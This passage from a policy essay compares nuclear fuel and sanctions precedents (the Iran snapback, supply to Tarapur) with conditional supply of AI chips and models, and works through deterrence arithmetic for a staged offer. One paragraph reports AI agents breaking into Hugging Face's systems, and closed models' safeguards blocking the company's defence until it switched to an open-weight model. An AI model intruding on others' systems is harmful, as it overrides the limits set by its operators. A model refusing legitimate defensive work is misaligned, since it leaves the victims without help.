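Iran's breaches were well known. In an August 2025 letter, France, Germany and Britain (E3, 2025) cited more than 60 IAEA reports over six years and a uranium stockpile over 40 times the limit. On 28 August, seven weeks before the option would expire, they triggered snapback, the process for restoring UN sanctions. They offered to delay it if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection duties and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. Davenport (2025), in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, reports that only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

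The procedure worked as its designers had intended but achieved little. Davenport expected hardly any economic effect because American sanctions had already done most of the damage. Iran said it would suspend an inspection arrangement it had made with the IAEA less than three weeks earlier, and Russia called the snapback illegal. The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that the two countries blocked a panel that would have monitored the sanctions. The Council had never approved the panel's members. Inspectors still could not verify what had happened to 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that by November, Iranian members of parliament were debating whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

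The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 make it hard to isolate the effect of snapback. But the case shows that an automatic penalty can bypass a veto and still go unenforced. An alliance is better able to enforce a penalty than the Security Council because it can cancel shipments of its own chips without Russia's help.

### Fuel for Tarapur

General Electric built two power reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, which began commercial operation in 1969. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States would supply the reactors with enriched uranium until 1993, and India would accept safeguards on them. India made its 1974 bomb with plutonium from a different reactor, CIRUS, but the bomb still disrupted Tarapur's fuel supply.

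American fuel deliveries to India became unreliable before they stopped. Ministers told the Parliament of India (1978) that a consignment due in September 1977 was late because the US Congress was considering a non-proliferation bill, and that President Carter had promised to send the fuel. Carter signed the bill in March 1978. It required safeguards at all of India's peaceful nuclear sites, which went beyond the 1963 agreement. India refused, and American deliveries ended in the early 1980s. Business India (1993) reports that an embargo on spare parts had also cut the capacity of each reactor from 210 megawatts to 160.

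France took over the supply of uranium to India with American consent. Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reports that France later decided to stop too, when the original 30-year term ended. China sent fuel in 1995 and Russia in 2001. India never opened all its nuclear sites to inspectors, and it tested more nuclear weapons in 1998. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* reports that President Bush still promised in 2005 to seek full civil nuclear cooperation with India.

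The United States knew of India's nuclear explosion at once and could stop its own fuel deliveries, but it could not keep other countries from supplying India for long. It had also cut off fuel to a plant that inspectors could visit because of what India had done at one they couldn't, which gave India less reason to accept inspectors elsewhere. The arrangement still partly worked, because France supplied fuel under safeguards, which kept them in place for another decade.

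The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a legal brief from an American group that opposes proliferation, urged Washington to act before the contract ended in 1993, because after the last delivery it would have no fuel left to withhold. In India's view, plutonium in the spent fuel might also be free of restrictions once the contract ended. AI chips give a supplier more lasting leverage, because a buyer that wants to keep up always needs the next generation.

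### What a recipient can do instead

A government that has read these histories will look for a second supplier, or try to do without any supplier. It has a recent reason to do so, because in the June 2026 model shutdown Washington cut off British testers who had broken no rule. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Pakistan warned the Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

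Even a company in a friendly country can be unable to use the model it needs. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council that when OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems, his team first tried to defend them with closed American models. The models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open-weight Chinese model instead.

Almost no state has enough chips to build a frontier model, but a ministry with a modest number can download and run a Chinese open-weight model only months behind the best closed ones. Chinese companies may keep their next model private, so a state that relies on them for it has exchanged one uncertain supplier for another, but it can keep using the model it already has.

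This alternative weakens the threat of a cut-off. Suppose a health ministry values an American network service at 100, and a Chinese model on its own machines at 85. Losing the American service would leave it 15 worse off. If *d* − *u* is 0.5, the threat deters only breaches worth less than 7.5 to the ministry. The alliance would have more power over a state that needed the alliance's chips, or a restricted model with no published Chinese equivalent.

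China also wants to offer an institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that Premier Li Qiang's 2025 proposal for it included training, research partnerships and the sharing of open-source models. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. The signatories include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), but no major Western democracy.

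So far the organisation is a weak substitute for the alliance's technology. President Xi pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. If the 28 other founders split these equally, each would get about 36 a year. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's account of the founding, mentions no supply of chips, no budget and no date on which the agreement takes effect. But the organisation offers members a part in its affairs from the beginning, which most would not get from a coalition of democracies.

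Some American officials argued for selling reactors on the grounds that another country would make the sale if the United States didn't, and that being a leading supplier gave it the most control (Sarkar, 2018). But supplying gives control only if the supplier is willing to stop. A company that sells chips to keep Huawei out will be reluctant to cancel the next order, and the buyer will know that.

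### Design choices and their costs

Delivering in small stages keeps *V* high, because the recipient always has more to gain by waiting, and limits what the recipient can take if it leaves. The drawback is delay, and a recipient can't easily tell a cautious supplier from one that never meant to deliver, as North Korea's complaints about its reactors show. An alliance should therefore publish the date and the test for each stage, and pay compensation if it misses a date without good reason.

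Short renewals put the burden of agreement on those who want access to continue. If a licence lapses each year unless the members renew it, a recipient's one loyal friend in the alliance can't protect it. But if a single member can block renewal, the recipient also depends on the domestic politics of every member. Suppose each of ten members has a 5% chance per year of blocking it over some unrelated quarrel. The chance that at least one does so is

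1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If it takes two members to block, the chance falls to about 9%. Investors would still hesitate to finance a data centre on a one-year licence, so the yearly decision should apply to new deliveries, and chips already installed should have a longer licence.

Penalties should match the breach. A late list of customers could delay the next shipment by a month, an undeclared tenant could cancel it, and passing chips to China could end the agreement. The alliance could then respond to a minor breach without losing its other gains, which the United States failed to do in 2002. However, a rich state may accept a small penalty and keep breaching, so the penalty should rise with each repeat.

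The alliance also needs someone to decide whether a breach has happened. Under the Iran deal, the IAEA reported the facts and governments chose the consequences. A similar body for AI would make it harder for a supplier to invent a breach, or for a recipient to dismiss a real one as politics. But it would be slow, and intelligence agencies may refuse to show it their best evidence. As a compromise, the alliance could suspend deliveries immediately, but they would resume after 30 days unless a panel chosen by both sides had confirmed the breach. A panel still couldn't make a supplier keep its promises, since Trump left the Iran deal even though the IAEA had found Iran in compliance.

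Guaranteeing supply to states that comply lowers *u*, their chance of losing access undeservedly. In the nuclear trade, for example, the IAEA has since 2019 kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for states that meet their safeguards duties but can't get fuel on the market. There are doubts about how much such guarantees achieve. In *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, Cleary reviews earlier ones and thinks optimism that the United States can talk states out of making their own fuel is misplaced.

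For AI, the alliance could reserve computing power in several member states, so that an order from Washington would not cut off every hospital abroad. Most of the leading models are American, though, and American law may still apply to a copy in Toronto. A cheaper guarantee is to help each hospital keep an older open-weight model ready on its own machines. This gives away no secrets, because anyone can already download the model. Having a backup makes a cut-off less painful and therefore a weaker threat, but the alliance should be more willing to carry out a threat that doesn't endanger patients.

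### A three-stage offer

Suppose the alliance makes an offer to a Gulf partner state with good data centres and a poor human-rights record. The quantities in the table are invented, though stage two includes about as many chips as the United States first licensed for G42.

| Stage | What the alliance provides | What the state does first | What it keeps if it defects | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
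| One: months 1–12 | Network use of ordinary models for named hospitals and universities | Removes Huawei equipment and agrees to a list of users | Answers already received | The service and every later stage |
| Two: months 13–30 | 36,000 chips in six quarterly shipments of 6,000 | Passes an inspection before each shipment | Chips already delivered | Later shipments, repairs, the network service and stage three |
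| Three: from month 31 | 50,000 new chips a year, a place in the members' research layer of a joint laboratory, and supervised queries to a restricted model | Gives up its own frontier training runs and passes a yearly review | All its chips, and what its scientists have learned | Next year's chips, its place in the laboratory and the queries |

If the state defects in stage one, it does the alliance little harm, apart from any distillation the alliance failed to notice. If it seizes the chips halfway through stage two, it gets 18,000 of them, worth about half a billion dollars. These are equivalent to about 45,000 H100s, or 0.3% of Stanford's figure for the world's stock. The alliance would regret the loss but could tolerate it.

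With each shipment, the state gains more from cheating and has less to lose. Suppose it could raise the value of its chips by 30% by secretly renting them to a barred Chinese company, and that *d* − *u* is 0.5. After three shipments, the gain from cheating is worth 5,400 chips. The 18,000 chips still to come, multiplied by 0.5, are worth 9,000, so the state does better by complying. After five shipments, the gain has risen to 9,000, while the last 6,000 chips are worth only 3,000. The prospect of further shipments therefore can't keep the state compliant until the end of stage two.

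Stage three has to supply the rest of the incentive, and the state must believe it will get the chips. If it is certain of the first 50,000, it has 56,000 to lose, which is more than enough to deter cheating. If it sees only a one-in-five chance of getting them, they count as 10,000 and it has 16,000 to lose. Multiplied by 0.5, that is 8,000, slightly less than it would gain by cheating. The alliance should therefore sign the stage-three contract before stage two ends, and make the first delivery depend only on the inspections.

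By the later years of stage three the state holds many chips, but the old ones are worth less to rent out. If their rental value halves every year, the state's stock levels off at the equivalent of about 100,000 new chips, and the gain from cheating at about 30,000. The next year's shipment alone would count for 25,000, which is too little to deter cheating, but the next two together would count for 50,000. The deterrent therefore works only if the state expects the arrangement to last at least two more years. An alliance that plans to end the arrangement should say so only after it has checked where the chips are.

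By then the alliance also has more to lose. If its companies have moved a tenth of their computing power into the partner state, ending the agreement could hurt them more than most breaches would, and the state could reasonably expect them to lobby against a penalty. Limiting how much computing power the alliance places in any one partner state would keep the threat of a penalty believable, but it would leave some cheap electricity unused.

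The arithmetic holds only if the state cares most about money and chips. A ruler who believes that a protest movement could overthrow him may value a tool for finding its leaders more than any number of future shipments, and then no penalty in the table would deter him. To prevent that breach, the alliance has to withhold what he would need to commit it from the start.
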